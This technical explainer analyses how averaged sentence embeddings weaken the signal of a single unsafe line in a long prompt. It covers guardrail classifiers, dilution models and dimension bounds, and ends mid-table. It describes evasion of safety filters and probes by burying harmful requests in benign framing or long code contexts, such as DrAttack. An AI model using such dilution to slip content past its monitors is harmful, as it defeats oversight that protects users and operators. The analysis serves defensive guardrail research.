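# Information loss in fixed-size sentence embeddings of long or multi-topic prompts, and classifying prompts by segments

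## How a prompt is turned into one vector and classified

A sentence embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a piece of text. A neural network called an encoder computes it. How many numbers it contains, called its dimension, doesn't depend on the length of the text, so a greeting and a ten-page contract might each become 384 numbers. Encoders learn to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, which lets software compare texts by arithmetic. Search engines use this to rank documents, and chatbot developers use it to screen what users type.

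Companies that offer a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, often put a guardrail in front of it, which is a classifier that sorts incoming prompts into safe and unsafe. Many guardrails are themselves language models with billions of parameters, or adjustable numbers. A lighter design turns the prompt into a single vector, called an embedding, and passes it to a small classifier. In *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of patients' questions to medical assistants, classifiers of this kind had about thirty times the throughput of guardrail language models. Speed matters because the guardrail delays every message. Small classifiers can also protect privacy. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflex-Guard* that a filter small enough to run locally lets healthcare, finance and legal firms avoid sending users' prompts to an outside moderation service.

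### From text to vector

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In English, 512 tokens are roughly 300 to 400 words, according to *Computing Embeddings* in the documentation of the Sentence Transformers embedding library. The encoder then computes one vector for each token, which also depends on the neighbouring tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in a sentence about loans.

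A prompt of n tokens now has n vectors, and the classifier needs one. Pooling is the step that reduces them. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, adapted Google's BERT encoder to produce sentence embeddings and compared three ways of doing it. Mean pooling averages the token vectors coordinate by coordinate:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each coordinate. First-token pooling (often called "CLS pooling") uses only the vector of a special token that the software adds to the start of every text, assuming that the encoder has captured the meaning of the whole text in that vector. For example, if a text has three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4), mean pooling gives (2, 2), max pooling gives (3, 4), and first-token pooling gives (1, 0), provided the first token is the special one.

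How much the pooling method matters depends on how the encoder was trained. Reimers and Gurevych measured how well each version's similarity scores agreed with human ratings of sentence pairs, where 100 is perfect agreement. After training on sentence pairs labelled as contradicting or implying each other, mean, max and first-token pooling scored 80.8, 79.1 and 79.8. After training directly on similarity ratings, max pooling scored 69.9 and the other two about 87. The test compared single sentences, so it doesn't show how each method performs on a page of text.

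Most systems then normalise the vector: they divide it by its own length, so that every text ends up as an arrow of length 1 and only the direction carries information. The toy vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). To compare two texts, the software computes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v means multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the library's example, "The weather is lovely today." has a similarity of 0.67 with "It's so sunny outside!" and 0.10 with "He drove to the stadium."

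### From vector to verdict

The simplest filter uses only cosine similarity. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that store the embeddings of known unsafe prompts and flag any new prompt whose similarity to a stored one exceeds a threshold. A nearest-neighbour classifier works similarly, but it also stores safe examples and gives the new prompt the majority label among the few closest examples.

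Both methods share a weakness of cosine similarity, which measures overall likeness. Kim and colleagues compared unsafe prompts with safe prompts that resemble them, on a scale where two random prompts average 0 and identical ones score 1. Encoders separated figurative phrases from literal ones fairly well, with an average similarity of 0.36. They did worse when only the context made a prompt safe (0.59). For example, most encoders gave similar vectors to a question about stealing a car and the same question about a car in a video game.

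Logistic regression is more selective. It learns from labelled examples one weight for each coordinate, plus a constant b, and turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

In this formula, x is the embedding, w the list of weights, and e the base of natural logarithms. Reimers and Gurevych found that BERT's vectors, used without further training, did decently as input to logistic regression but gave poor cosine similarities, worse than averages of much older word vectors. They explain that cosine similarity treats all dimensions equally, while logistic regression can give more weight to the useful ones. The embeddings of a long prompt with and without a particular passage may therefore have a high cosine similarity but still differ in the few coordinates a trained classifier relies on, so high similarity alone does not prove that the classifier will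 miss the passage.

Any classifier used as a filter needs a threshold score above which a prompt is blocked. Recall is the fraction of texts in a class that the classifier assigns to that class; for a safety filter, the class of interest is usually the unsafe one. The false-positive rate is the fraction of safe texts that the filter wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so choosing it means trading missed unsafe texts against wrongly flagged safe ones. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe text scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

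A classifier with a good AUROC can still miss many harmful prompts at the low false-positive rates operators usually require. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a 395-million-parameter encoder with a linear classifier on its pooled vector. On standard benchmarks, it matched a language-model guardrail three times its size that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and it used about a hundredth of the computation. At a 1% false-positive rate, the encoder's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning guardrail's was 10.1%.

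### Where the input stops

Every encoder has a maximum input length, and commonly used software truncates longer prompts, discarding any text past that limit. The discarded text has no effect on the vector, so no classifier that uses the vector can recover it.

Encoders limit the length of their input partly because the time and memory used by a standard transformer (the network design behind BERT) grow with the square of the text's length. BERT also cannot process more than 512 tokens at once because it learned a separate marker for each of the first 512 positions and has none for later ones, as *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains. Many small encoders are based on BERT and kept this limit.

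Other models are deliberately set to cut their input earlier. The popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which produces 384-dimensional vectors, cuts it at 256 tokens. When a user proposed raising the limit to 512, Tom Aarsen replied for the library's maintainers in *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json* that 256 roughly matches the length of the training texts and that encoders do not automatically generalise to longer ones. In his test on a search benchmark of COVID research, the 512 limit took almost twice as long and scored slightly worse on the quality of the top ten results (0.461 against 0.472). A limit of 32 tokens scored best, at 0.597. In a separate thread, *Embeddings quality for inputs longer than 128 tokens*, Aarsen agreed that the training texts had in fact stopped at 128 tokens.

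Applying the 32-token result to safety filtering would be a mistake. Search mostly depends on a document's topic, which the opening words tend to give, but a safety filter has to detect the one sentence that departs from the topic, wherever it appears.

Some small encoders now accept more than 512 tokens. *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) presents an IBM encoder with 47 million parameters and 384 dimensions that accepts 8,192 tokens, although the last stage of its training used texts of at most 1,024. The Ettin encoders in *Seq vs Seq* (2025) start at 17 million parameters and were trained on sequences of up to 7,999 tokens. Among larger models, the Qwen3 embedding family accepts 32,768 tokens and produces vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, according to *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026). An operator can therefore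 avoid truncation, but pooling still reduces every text to a vector of the same size, so the IBM encoder produces 384 numbers whether the text has eight tokens or 8,192.

### Two filters in detail

Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) built an early filter of this type in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*. They trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on AEGIS, a dataset of prompts and conversations that Nvidia had people label by type of harm. Each training example has three texts, two with the same label and one with a different label, and training adjusts the encoder until the vectors of the matching pair are closer together than those of the mismatched pair by a set distance. The trained encoder uses mean pooling to turn each text into one 768-dimensional vector, which a small neural network then classifies.

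The system has about 67 million parameters and classified 88.83% of the test prompts correctly. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, was 0.89, equal to the best score among the much larger guardrails it was compared with. The comparison is rough, because Zheng and colleagues dropped the prompts that annotators had marked as ambiguous and took the competitors' scores from earlier work. They also timed their filter at about 0.05 seconds, against more than 140 seconds for a guardrail with 7 billion parameters. That gap is unlikely to be typical, since Ahmed and colleagues cite 0.255 seconds for the comparable Llama Guard 2.

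More useful here are their ablations, experiments that change one design choice at a time. Each figure is the average of four training runs.

| Dimension | Accuracy | Pooling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.95% | mean | 87.56% |
| 512 | 87.56% | max | 87.97% |
| 1,024 | 87.46% | first token | 86.89% |
| 1,536 | 88.33% | | |

Neither choice changed accuracy by much more than one point. The test set has 1,037 prompts, so one point is about ten prompts, and accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with dimension. The amount of training data mattered more. Accuracy rose from 83.9% with a fifth of the data to 87.8% with all of it.

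The results in the table suggest that 256 numbers may be enough to represent prompts like those in AEGIS. Most of these prompts were under 512 tokens, though, and the software truncated the rest. Zheng and colleagues did not vary the length of the prompts or combine safe and unsafe passages. The larger vectors are also a limited test of whether more dimensions preserve more information. DistilBERT produces 768 numbers per token, and the versions with 1,024 and 1,536 dimensions appear to come from an extra layer after pooling, which cannot restore information lost in pooling.

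For Reflex-Guard, the more recent system, Ahmed and colleagues trained seven standard classifiers on normalised 384-dimensional vectors from bge-small-en-v1.5, a 33-million-parameter encoder that they left unchanged. A preprocessing step decodes disguised text. The test set held 2,568 unsafe and 2,000 safe prompts, and the filter blocked any prompt that scored 0.25 or more.

| Classifier | Recall | AUROC | Mean time per prompt |
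|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (HistGradientBoosting) | 95.9% | 0.990 | 69.8 ms |
| Gradient boosting (LightGBM) | 95.8% | 0.990 | 54.9 ms |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 0.984 | 53.2 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 0.969 | 88.7 ms |

Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees. Reflex-Guard's headline result of 95.9% recall at 37.6 milliseconds pairs the recall of HistGradientBoosting with the time of LightGBM, and that time excludes overheads such as data conversion. With overheads, the filter takes about 50 to 70 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor, which is still fast, and the encoder accounts for most of that time.

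Logistic regression had a false-positive rate of 5.4%. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts were unsafe, it would catch about 95 of them and block about 535 harmless ones. Ahmed and colleagues write that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, but only 95.2% of the prompts that HistGradientBoosting flagged at a threshold of 0.25 were unsafe, which implies that about 120 harmless prompts scored above 0.25. These results are hard to reconcile, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

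Reflex-Guard's results on DrAttack are relevant to longer prompts. DrAttack splits up a harmful request and hides it in a harmless-looking frame, such as a research or teaching scenario. Reflex-Guard caught none of 60 such prompts at its normal threshold. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the frame weakening the harmful signal and moving the vector towards the safe region. They report catching all 60 with the threshold at 0.03.

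Ahmed and colleagues do not report how long their prompts were, or how many exceeded the 512-token limit of the encoder, which the Beijing institute BAAI released. It is also unclear how they pooled the token vectors, because they describe averaging but BAAI's configuration file for the encoder selects the first token.

### A prompt with one bad sentence

The benchmarks behind these numbers seldom include long prompts whose decisive content comes late. Na's encoder matched the reasoning guardrail when it read only 512 tokens, and Na explains that most prompts in public benchmarks are short or have their decisive content early.

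A user might instead paste in a plan for a twelve-day trip to Portugal, with trains, hotels, opening hours and restaurants. Between the sixth and seventh days, the plan includes the line "Then write my sister a message calling her worthless and saying nobody wants her on the trip." This is a mixed prompt, meaning it has both safe and unsafe passages. If the whole prompt is 400 tokens long and the line is 20, the unsafe share is 5%.

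The line would be an easy case for a filter trained on harassment if it were sent alone. Inside the itinerary, it is still well within a 512-token limit, so truncation does not remove it. But the classifier receives only a single vector of 384 or 768 numbers, and the other 380 tokens helped to set every one of them. This creates a risk of dilution, the weakening of a passage's signal as the text around it grows, which could leave the score below the threshold.

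## What averaging does to a prompt that mixes topics

A simple model gives a first estimate of how far the itinerary weakens the insulting line. Suppose a prompt consists of segments, such as sentences or paragraphs, and each segment has its own vector. The model assumes that the vector of the whole prompt is the average of the segment vectors, weighted by length, and that the classifier is linear, like logistic regression. Call w · x + b, before its conversion to a score between 0 and 1, the raw score; a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5. If the segments have vectors v₁, v₂, … and take up shares q₁, q₂, … of the prompt, the raw score of the whole prompt is

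w · (q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + …) + b = q₁(w · v₁ + b) + q₂(w · v₂ + b) + …

The shares add up to 1, so b splits among the segments in the same proportions. The prompt's raw score is therefore the average of its segments' raw scores, weighted by their shares.

Suppose safe segments score −2, an unsafe segment of the same length scores +4, and the filter flags any prompt whose average is above 0. With one safe segment beside the unsafe one, the average is +1 and the filter flags the prompt. With two safe segments the average is 0, and with three it is −0.5, so the prompt passes in both cases. Here, the filter flags a prompt only if more than one third of it is unsafe.

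For any safe score s, unsafe score u and threshold t, the filter flags a prompt with unsafe share q when qu + (1 − q)s > t, which rearranges to

q > (t − s) / (u − s)

A score's margin is its distance from the threshold. If safe segments have margin A and unsafe ones margin B, the condition becomes q > A / (A + B), so only the ratio of the margins matters. The unsafe share of the itinerary is 5%, so the filter flags the prompt only if the insulting line's margin is more than 19 times that of the travel plans. If the travel plans score −2, the line would have to score above +38. A line that scores +4 raises the whole prompt's score from −2 to −1.7, or from 0.12 to 0.15 after conversion.

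Lowering the threshold helps in principle. At a raw score of −1.8, the filter would flag any unsafe share above 3.3%. But safe prompts do not all score exactly −2, so this threshold would also flag every harmless prompt that scores slightly higher than usual. Reflex-Guard caught the DrAttack prompts only after a similar threshold cut. Averaging also protects harmless prompts. If the classifier misreads one of twenty harmless sentences as a +4, the average is still −1.7 and the prompt passes at the original threshold.

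Most systems also normalise the average, a step not yet included in the model. Dividing by the length of the average scales up w · x but leaves b unchanged, so it changes the critical share at which the filter flags the prompt. Suppose mixing topics has shortened the average to half the length of a segment vector. With the same segment scores as before, the critical share falls from 33% to 25% if b is −1 and rises to 42% if b is +1, both still well above 5%.

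*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that fits the averaging model exactly, with tokens as the segments. It is the simplest of the paper's probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal token vectors instead of a sentence embedding. It gives each token a linear score and averages the scores. After training on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, it missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks in long prompts, which were made by surrounding a harmful request with code repositories. The matching harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, so the unsafe share was probably 1% at most. At 1%, the probe detects an attack only if the unsafe tokens score above the threshold by an average of more than 99 times the amount by which the safe tokens fall below it. Some of the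 increase in misses may have another cause, since a language model's token vectors can themselves change in very long contexts.

### A weak signal among noise

Averaging shrinks the unsafe signal but does not erase it. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) proves this for an idealised case in which each document mixes several topics and each topic has its own typical words. The average of the word vectors is then a linear encoding of the topic mixture, and under a further assumption the mixture can be calculated back from that average. A text that is 5% harassment would have a vector 5% of the way from that of its other topics towards that of harassment, and a classifier could detect this with a threshold just above the score of purely safe text.

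In practice safe texts vary, and the small shift has to stand out from that variation. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, worked out how large the shift must be. In their model a text has L tokens, and each token vector is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Texts in one class also have a fixed signal of strength θ in R of their tokens, at positions that differ from text to text. Averaging leaves a signal of θR/L, while the noise in the same direction shrinks to 1/√L. The ratio of signal to noise is

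(θR / L) / (1 / √L) = θR / √L

The error rate of the best linear classifier on the average depends only on this ratio and on how common the two classes are. With the itinerary's 20 unsafe tokens and θ = 1, the ratio is 1 in a 400-token text and 0.2 in a 10,000-token text. If half of all texts contain the signal, the best linear classifier gets 31% of the 400-token texts and 46% of the 10,000-token texts wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

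For a passage of fixed size, the signal has to grow with the square root of the text's length. In the first model, the required margin grows faster, almost in proportion to length. The growth is slower here because noise averages out as texts get longer, so Barnfield and colleagues can move the threshold closer to the typical safe score. An operator who sets one threshold on short prompts and applies it to prompts of every length doesn't get that benefit.

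Barnfield and colleagues also analysed attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on each token's content. With a fixed number of signal tokens and the best possible settings, the error approaches zero as texts get longer, provided θ stays above √(2 log L) by some constant factor. This bound is about 3.5 for 400 tokens and 4.3 for 10,000. With plain averaging and a single signal token, θ must be 20 for 400 tokens and 100 for 10,000 just to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Tokens in real text are not independent noise, so these numbers are useful mainly for comparing how the required θ grows with text length.

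### How far the text vector lies from its sentences

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, studied the geometry of averaging without reference to any classifier. Take k sentences with vectors of length 1, and let C be the mean cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) over all pairs of them. Average the vectors, normalise the result to get the text vector, and let D be the mean cosine distance from the text vector to the sentences. Their Theorem 1 is

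D = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) C)

The proof is short. Write μ for the average before normalisation, so the sentence vectors add up to kμ and the text vector is μ/‖μ‖. The similarities between the text vector and the k sentences add up to kμ · μ/‖μ‖ = k‖μ‖. Their mean is ‖μ‖, and therefore D = 1 − ‖μ‖. To find ‖μ‖, expand its square into the k² dot products between sentence vectors, divided by k². In k of these products a sentence meets itself, which gives 1. The other k(k − 1) products have a mean of 1 − C. So

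‖μ‖² = (k + k(k − 1)(1 − C)) / k² = 1 − ((k − 1)/k) C

and taking the square root gives the theorem.

If ten sentences have vectors at right angles to one another, the average cosine distance between them (C) is 1, and their average distance from the text's vector (D) is 0.68. If the ten sentences are on related subjects, with C = 0.3, D is only 0.15. Increasing the number of sentences to a hundred raises D to 0.90 when C is 1, but only to 0.16 when C is 0.3. On this account, variety within a text moves its vector away from its sentences much more than length does.

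D averages over all the sentences, so it can be low even when the text vector barely reflects the one sentence a safety filter needs to find. Suppose 19 travel sentences have a similarity of 0.7 with each other, and the insulting line has a similarity of 0.2 with each of them. D for the whole prompt is only 0.18. The travel sentences have a similarity of 0.84 with the text vector, but the insulting line has 0.29. The text vectors with and without the line have a similarity of 0.998. If a filter stores known unsafe prompts and one is identical to the line, the line alone would match it with a similarity of 1. The whole itinerary would reach 0.29, and it would reach 0.24 even without the line.

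Gao and colleagues tested whether real encoders behave as Theorem 1 predicts. Using abstracts of scientific papers, they drew 200 groups of ten consecutive sentences, 200 groups of ten sentences from different places in one document, and 200 groups of ten sentences picked at random from the whole collection. The encoder bge-large turned each sentence into a vector, and then turned the ten sentences joined together into one joint vector. The more the sentences differed from one another, the further the joint vector was from the sentence vectors, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean that the two distances rank the groups identically). Across five encoders and five collections of text, the correlation ranged from 0.82 to 0.99.

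The correlation is weaker evidence for averaging than it looks, because the check on bge-large did not test literal averaging. Gao and colleagues list BGE, the family that includes bge-large, among the encoders that use mean pooling. But BAAI configured bge-large to use the first token's vector, and according to BGE's documentation, mean pooling makes its results significantly worse.

A high correlation would also be likely for an encoder that doesn't average. For any text vector z of length 1, the mean distance to the sentences is 1 − z · μ, which is smallest when z is the normalised average. That minimum is 1 − ‖μ‖, the value in Theorem 1, and it rises for every encoder as the sentences become more scattered, whatever its pooling. A rank correlation also doesn't test whether the measured distances match the formula's values. The experiment confirms that a single vector cannot stay close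 to many different sentences, but it gives little evidence about whether the vector retains information about one particular sentence.

Gao and colleagues use this geometry to define semantic shift, a measure of how much the meaning changes from sentence to sentence within one text. It is the product of two quantities:

shift = (sum of the distances between neighbouring sentences) × (mean distance over all pairs)

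If a text has two sentences about trains and two about cooking, with a distance of 0.1 within a topic and 0.8 between topics, the mean distance over all pairs is 0.57 in any order. If the train sentences come first, the distances between neighbouring sentences add up to 1.0, and multiplying by the mean gives a shift of 0.57. If the topics alternate, the neighbouring distances add up to 2.4 and the shift is 1.36. Repeating one sentence gives a shift of 0, however long the text gets.

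In an experiment with lengthened texts, Gao and colleagues found that shift explained the crowding of the resulting vectors better than length did. But shift has two drawbacks as a measure of dilution. Plain averaging produces the same vector for both orders of the trains and cooking sentences, so their difference in shift can matter only if the encoder responds to order. Shift is also a sum that grows with the number of sentences, so it isn't independent of length. The insulting line raises the itinerary's shift from 1.7 (for twenty travel sentences) to 2.3, but a longer harmless itinerary would have the same effect.

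### Why mixed texts come to resemble one another

According to Theorem 2 of Gao and colleagues, replacing each of n vectors of length 1 with the average of itself and k others drawn at random from the collection reduces the collection's expected spread, and a larger k reduces it more. Spread here is 1 minus the mean dot product over all pairs. Gao and colleagues conclude that pooling inevitably makes an embedding space collapse towards its centre.

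The inequality is correct, but the reduction is tiny. Their proof puts it at

(1 − a²)(1 − S) / n

where S is the mean pairwise similarity of the original vectors and a = (n − 1 − k) / ((k + 1)(n − 1)) is a shrinkage factor between 0 and 1. For 1,000 vectors with S = 0.2 and groups of ten (k = 9), a is 0.1 and the spread falls from 0.8 to 0.7992. With a million vectors the change would be a thousand times smaller.

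This happens because the dot product of two averages equals the average of the dot products between the two groups' members. If the groups have no member in common, the expected dot product of their averages is still S. The spread falls slightly only because some groups share a vector, which becomes rarer as the collection grows. Even if every group contained the entire collection, making all the averages identical, the spread would fall by only (1 − S)/n, because that average would be a short vector, whose dot product with itself is small.

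A sizeable effect appears once the system normalises the averages, as most systems do. Gao and colleagues remark that the spread must fall further when measured by cosine, without calculating by how much. The algebra of Theorem 1 supplies the answer. The average of m random vectors from a large collection has a squared length of about (1 + (m − 1)S)/m. Dividing S by this gives the typical cosine similarity between two such averages:

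mS / (1 + (m − 1)S)

When S = 0.2, two single vectors have a similarity of 0.2, two averages of ten vectors have 0.71, and two averages of fifty have 0.93. The similarity rises because the vectors have something in common. If S were 0, the averages would remain at right angles, no matter how many vectors went into them.

Gao and colleagues measured the mean distance between sentences for five encoders. The first column of figures below shows their results averaged over the five collections of text. The other two columns are predictions, calculated from those distances using the formulas, for groups of ten random sentences under plain averaging.

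| Encoder | Mean distance between sentences | Distance from average to its ten sentences | Similarity between two averages of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-large | 0.235 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| e5-large | 0.250 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| bge-large | 0.576 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.797 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.837 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

gte-large gives all sentences fairly similar vectors, so a distance of 0.11 is large on its scale. Its low distances therefore do not mean that it preserves more of each sentence. Gao and colleagues point out that encoders whose vectors have very different spreads perform about equally well in practice, and that spread alone does not predict quality.

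The formula implies that long prompts with quite different mixtures of topics have embeddings near a common centre. Since most text is harmless, a safety classifier trained on short prompts probably scores that centre as safe.

### Where real encoders depart from the average

All of these results assume that the text vector is a plain average of the vectors the encoder would give each sentence alone. To extend the argument to first-token pooling, Gao and colleagues had to leave out several parts of the transformer, including its non-linear steps. How well the approximation holds has to be measured.

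Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, fitted each document's vector as a weighted sum of the vectors of its separate sentences. Across eight models and five datasets, the weighted sums explained 88% of the variance on average, and between 75% and 99% in individual cases. This supports a weighted average as a rough description, but it is much less informative about a single passage. They chose the weights separately for each document to get the best fit, and adding sentences can only improve such a fit. Removing the insulting line from the itinerary also changes the averaged vector by only 0.002 in cosine similarity, so a fit could be excellent whether or not the encoder kept the line.

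The fitted weights were unequal. Earlier sentences tended to get larger ones, even after Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences, although the correlation with position was weak (−0.08 to −0.13). Unequal weights are easy to add to the first model. If the encoder weights each unsafe token r times as heavily as a safe one, safe segments at −2 and unsafe ones at +4 give a critical share of

q > 1 / (2r + 1)

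With r = 1, the required share is again one third. With r = 2 it falls to 20%, and if the unsafe passage gets half the normal weight, it rises to 50%. The itinerary would be flagged only if the encoder weighted the insulting line more than 9.5 times as heavily as the travel plans.

Encoders weight some words more than others. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, studied encoders trained to give similar sentences nearby vectors and push others apart. They estimated how much each word contributes to the sentence vector and compared this with the word's information gain, a measure of how much seeing the word changes which other words to expect. Information gain is higher for "guitar" than for "the". In most of these encoders, it accounted for about 20% to 32% of the variation in word weights, mostly far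 more than in the same models before this training.

This preference is too mild to solve the problem in the itinerary example. In one typical encoder, a word's weight rose by 0.17 times the average weight for each unit of information gain, so a word would need a gain about 50 units higher than an average word to count ten times as much. Information gain also doesn't measure harm, so a rare place name in the travel plans may well outweigh "worthless". Kurita and colleagues used single sentences and left the effect of text length to later work.

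Encoders also mix context before they pool, so the vectors for the insulting line already reflect the trains and hotels around it. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) found that in many encoders the token vectors of a text end up close together. Averaging hides a difference between two texts when their token vectors have similar averages but are spread out differently. The paper's measure of this loss runs from 0 to 1. On pairs of Wikipedia texts, it averaged 0.40 for BERT and 0.02 for GTE-base, a version of BERT trained further on similar and dissimilar texts. One encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, instead had a higher loss (0.31) than the model it came from (0.24).

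Hara and colleagues suggest that the further training makes the token vectors more alike because it adjusts only their average, which works best if every token already reflects the meaning of the whole text. This makes averaging seem to lose less information, but it does not necessarily help with a mixed prompt. If the itinerary's token vectors are nearly alike before pooling, the encoder's layers have already determined how much of the insulting line they all carry, and averaging loses little more. Hara and colleagues compared separate texts with each other, so their results don't show how much of one unusual sentence survives the encoder's layers.

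Search provides more direct evidence of dilution. *SkillRep* (2026) studies systems that find the right "skill", a document of instructions, for an AI agent's request. When the study added sections that the request did not need to each correct document, search with one vector per document became less accurate because of the diluting content, not the extra length. Another test took the section that best matched the request and removed the words they shared. This lowered the similarity between that section and the request by 0.050, but lowered the similarity between the whole document and the request by only 0.007, about a seventh as much. Removing equally rare words that were not shared lowered neither. A trained classifier might still detect the small change in the whole-document vector.

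Training can also teach a system to give more weight to the relevant tokens. Besides the averaging probe, Kramár and colleagues tested an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and so could in principle ignore a million tokens of code surrounding a harmful request. After training on short prompts, it missed 87.9% of the attacks in long ones. After training on long prompts as well, the same kind of probe missed only 1.3%, but its false-positive rate on long harmless prompts rose from 0% to 1.2%, and the training cost 22 times as much. The probe had access to every token vector, but a classifier that receives only a sentence embedding does not, so the encoder itself would have to learn which tokens to favor.

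## How many topics a vector of fixed dimension can hold

Even if an encoder learned which tokens to favour, and gave the insulting line as much weight as the twelve days of travel plans around it, it would still reduce the prompt to 384 or 768 numbers. Those numbers would have to represent any of the thousands of topics a prompt might touch on. Most of the theory on how many topics such a vector can represent comes from research on search engines.

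### The question as geometry

Suppose each of n possible topics has a detector, a vector of length 1 whose dot product with a text's vector is the text's score for that topic. A vector u, also of length 1, correctly represents a text that covers k of the topics if its scores for those k topics are all higher than its scores for the other n − k. Rounding or a small change of wording could reverse a tiny lead, so the two groups of scores must be at least 2g apart. A threshold in the middle of that gap then leaves a margin of at least g on both sides. The problem is to find the smallest number of dimensions in which every possible choice of k topics has such a vector.

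The papers on this subject describe a search engine in which k of n documents are relevant to a query. The query's vector corresponds to the text's vector here, and the documents' vectors correspond to the detectors. The mathematics is the same because u · v = v · u.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower bound on the dimension d:

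d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/g)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k topics out of n. The proof shows that the text vectors must keep their distance from one another, and then counts how many fit. Take two different sets of k topics, S and T, with text vectors u_S and u_T. Some topic i belongs to S but not to T, and some topic j belongs to T but not to S. The vector u_S scores at least 2g higher with detector v_i than with v_j, and u_T scores at least 2g higher with v_j than with v_i. Adding the two inequalities gives

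(u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4g

A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, and two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so u_S and u_T must be at least 2g apart. Balls of radius g around the C(n, k) text vectors therefore do not overlap. They all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + g around the origin. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so C(n, k) · gᵈ ≤ (1 + g)ᵈ, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

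For a margin of 0.1, which Weller and colleagues regard as roughly standard, the minimum dimensions are:

| Possible topics (n) | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 13 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 6 | 23 | 135 | – |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |

A prompt that covers ten topics out of a thousand needs at least 23 dimensions, far fewer than the 384 of a small encoder. Weller and colleagues emphasize the other end of the table, where the minimum exceeds the number of dimensions that web-scale search engines use. The proof gives only minimums, and does not show that any of them is enough.

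### Why the margin shrinks as topics accumulate

Weller and colleagues' bound still holds in the last two columns, but no dimension is large enough to meet the requirement there. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that when n is much larger than k, the best possible margin in any dimension is about 1/(2√k). At k = 100 that is 0.05, so a margin of 0.1 is unattainable with 425 dimensions or any larger number. A margin of 0.1 is possible only up to about 25 topics per text.

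Bangachev and colleagues prove the limit with matrix norms. A shorter argument gets to the same place:

1. If every topic in the text scores at least 2g above every other topic, the mean score of the k topics is also at least 2g above the mean score of the rest.
2. The difference between those means is u · (a − b), where a is the mean of the k detectors and b the mean of the others. Since u has length 1, 2g is at most ‖a − b‖.
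3. Averaged over all choices of k detectors, ‖a − b‖² is at most n² / (k(n − k)(n − 1)), which is about 1/k when n is large. The requirement covers every choice, so 2g can be at most about 1/√k.

The average in the third line is the variance of a sample mean. As k grows, the mean of k randomly chosen detectors varies less around the mean of all detectors, so the more topics a text has, the less its detectors differ as a group from the rest.

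Plain averaging attains this limit when each topic has its own coordinate, so that the detectors are at right angles to each other. If the text vector is the normalised average of the detectors of the text's k topics, it scores 1/√k with each of those topics and 0 with all the others, a margin of 1/(2√k).

The vector has plenty of room for both topics in the itinerary, but the harassing line gets lost because the average weights topics by length. If travel and harassment are at right angles, the normalised average scores 0.71 on the harassment detector when the topics have equal weights, but only 0.05 with their actual shares of 95% and 5%.

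Giving each of n possible topics its own coordinate would take n dimensions, far more than necessary. Bangachev and colleagues proved that, for texts with k topics, a dimension proportional to k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient to get within a constant factor of the best margin. To prove sufficiency, they start from the best vectors in a high-dimensional space, project the detectors into a smaller one, and show that suitable text vectors must still exist there. The required dimension therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of possible topics, but almost in proportion to the number in the text.

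The theorem gives the rate of growth without a practical constant, so a rough calculation is more useful for judging 384 dimensions. Let the detectors point in random directions, and let the text vector be the normalised average of its k detectors. A topic that is present scores about 1/√k. An absent topic scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.051 for 384 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. With the threshold halfway between 0 and 1/√k, the share of absent topics that score above it is:

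| Topics in the text (k) | 384 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0006% | under 0.0001% |
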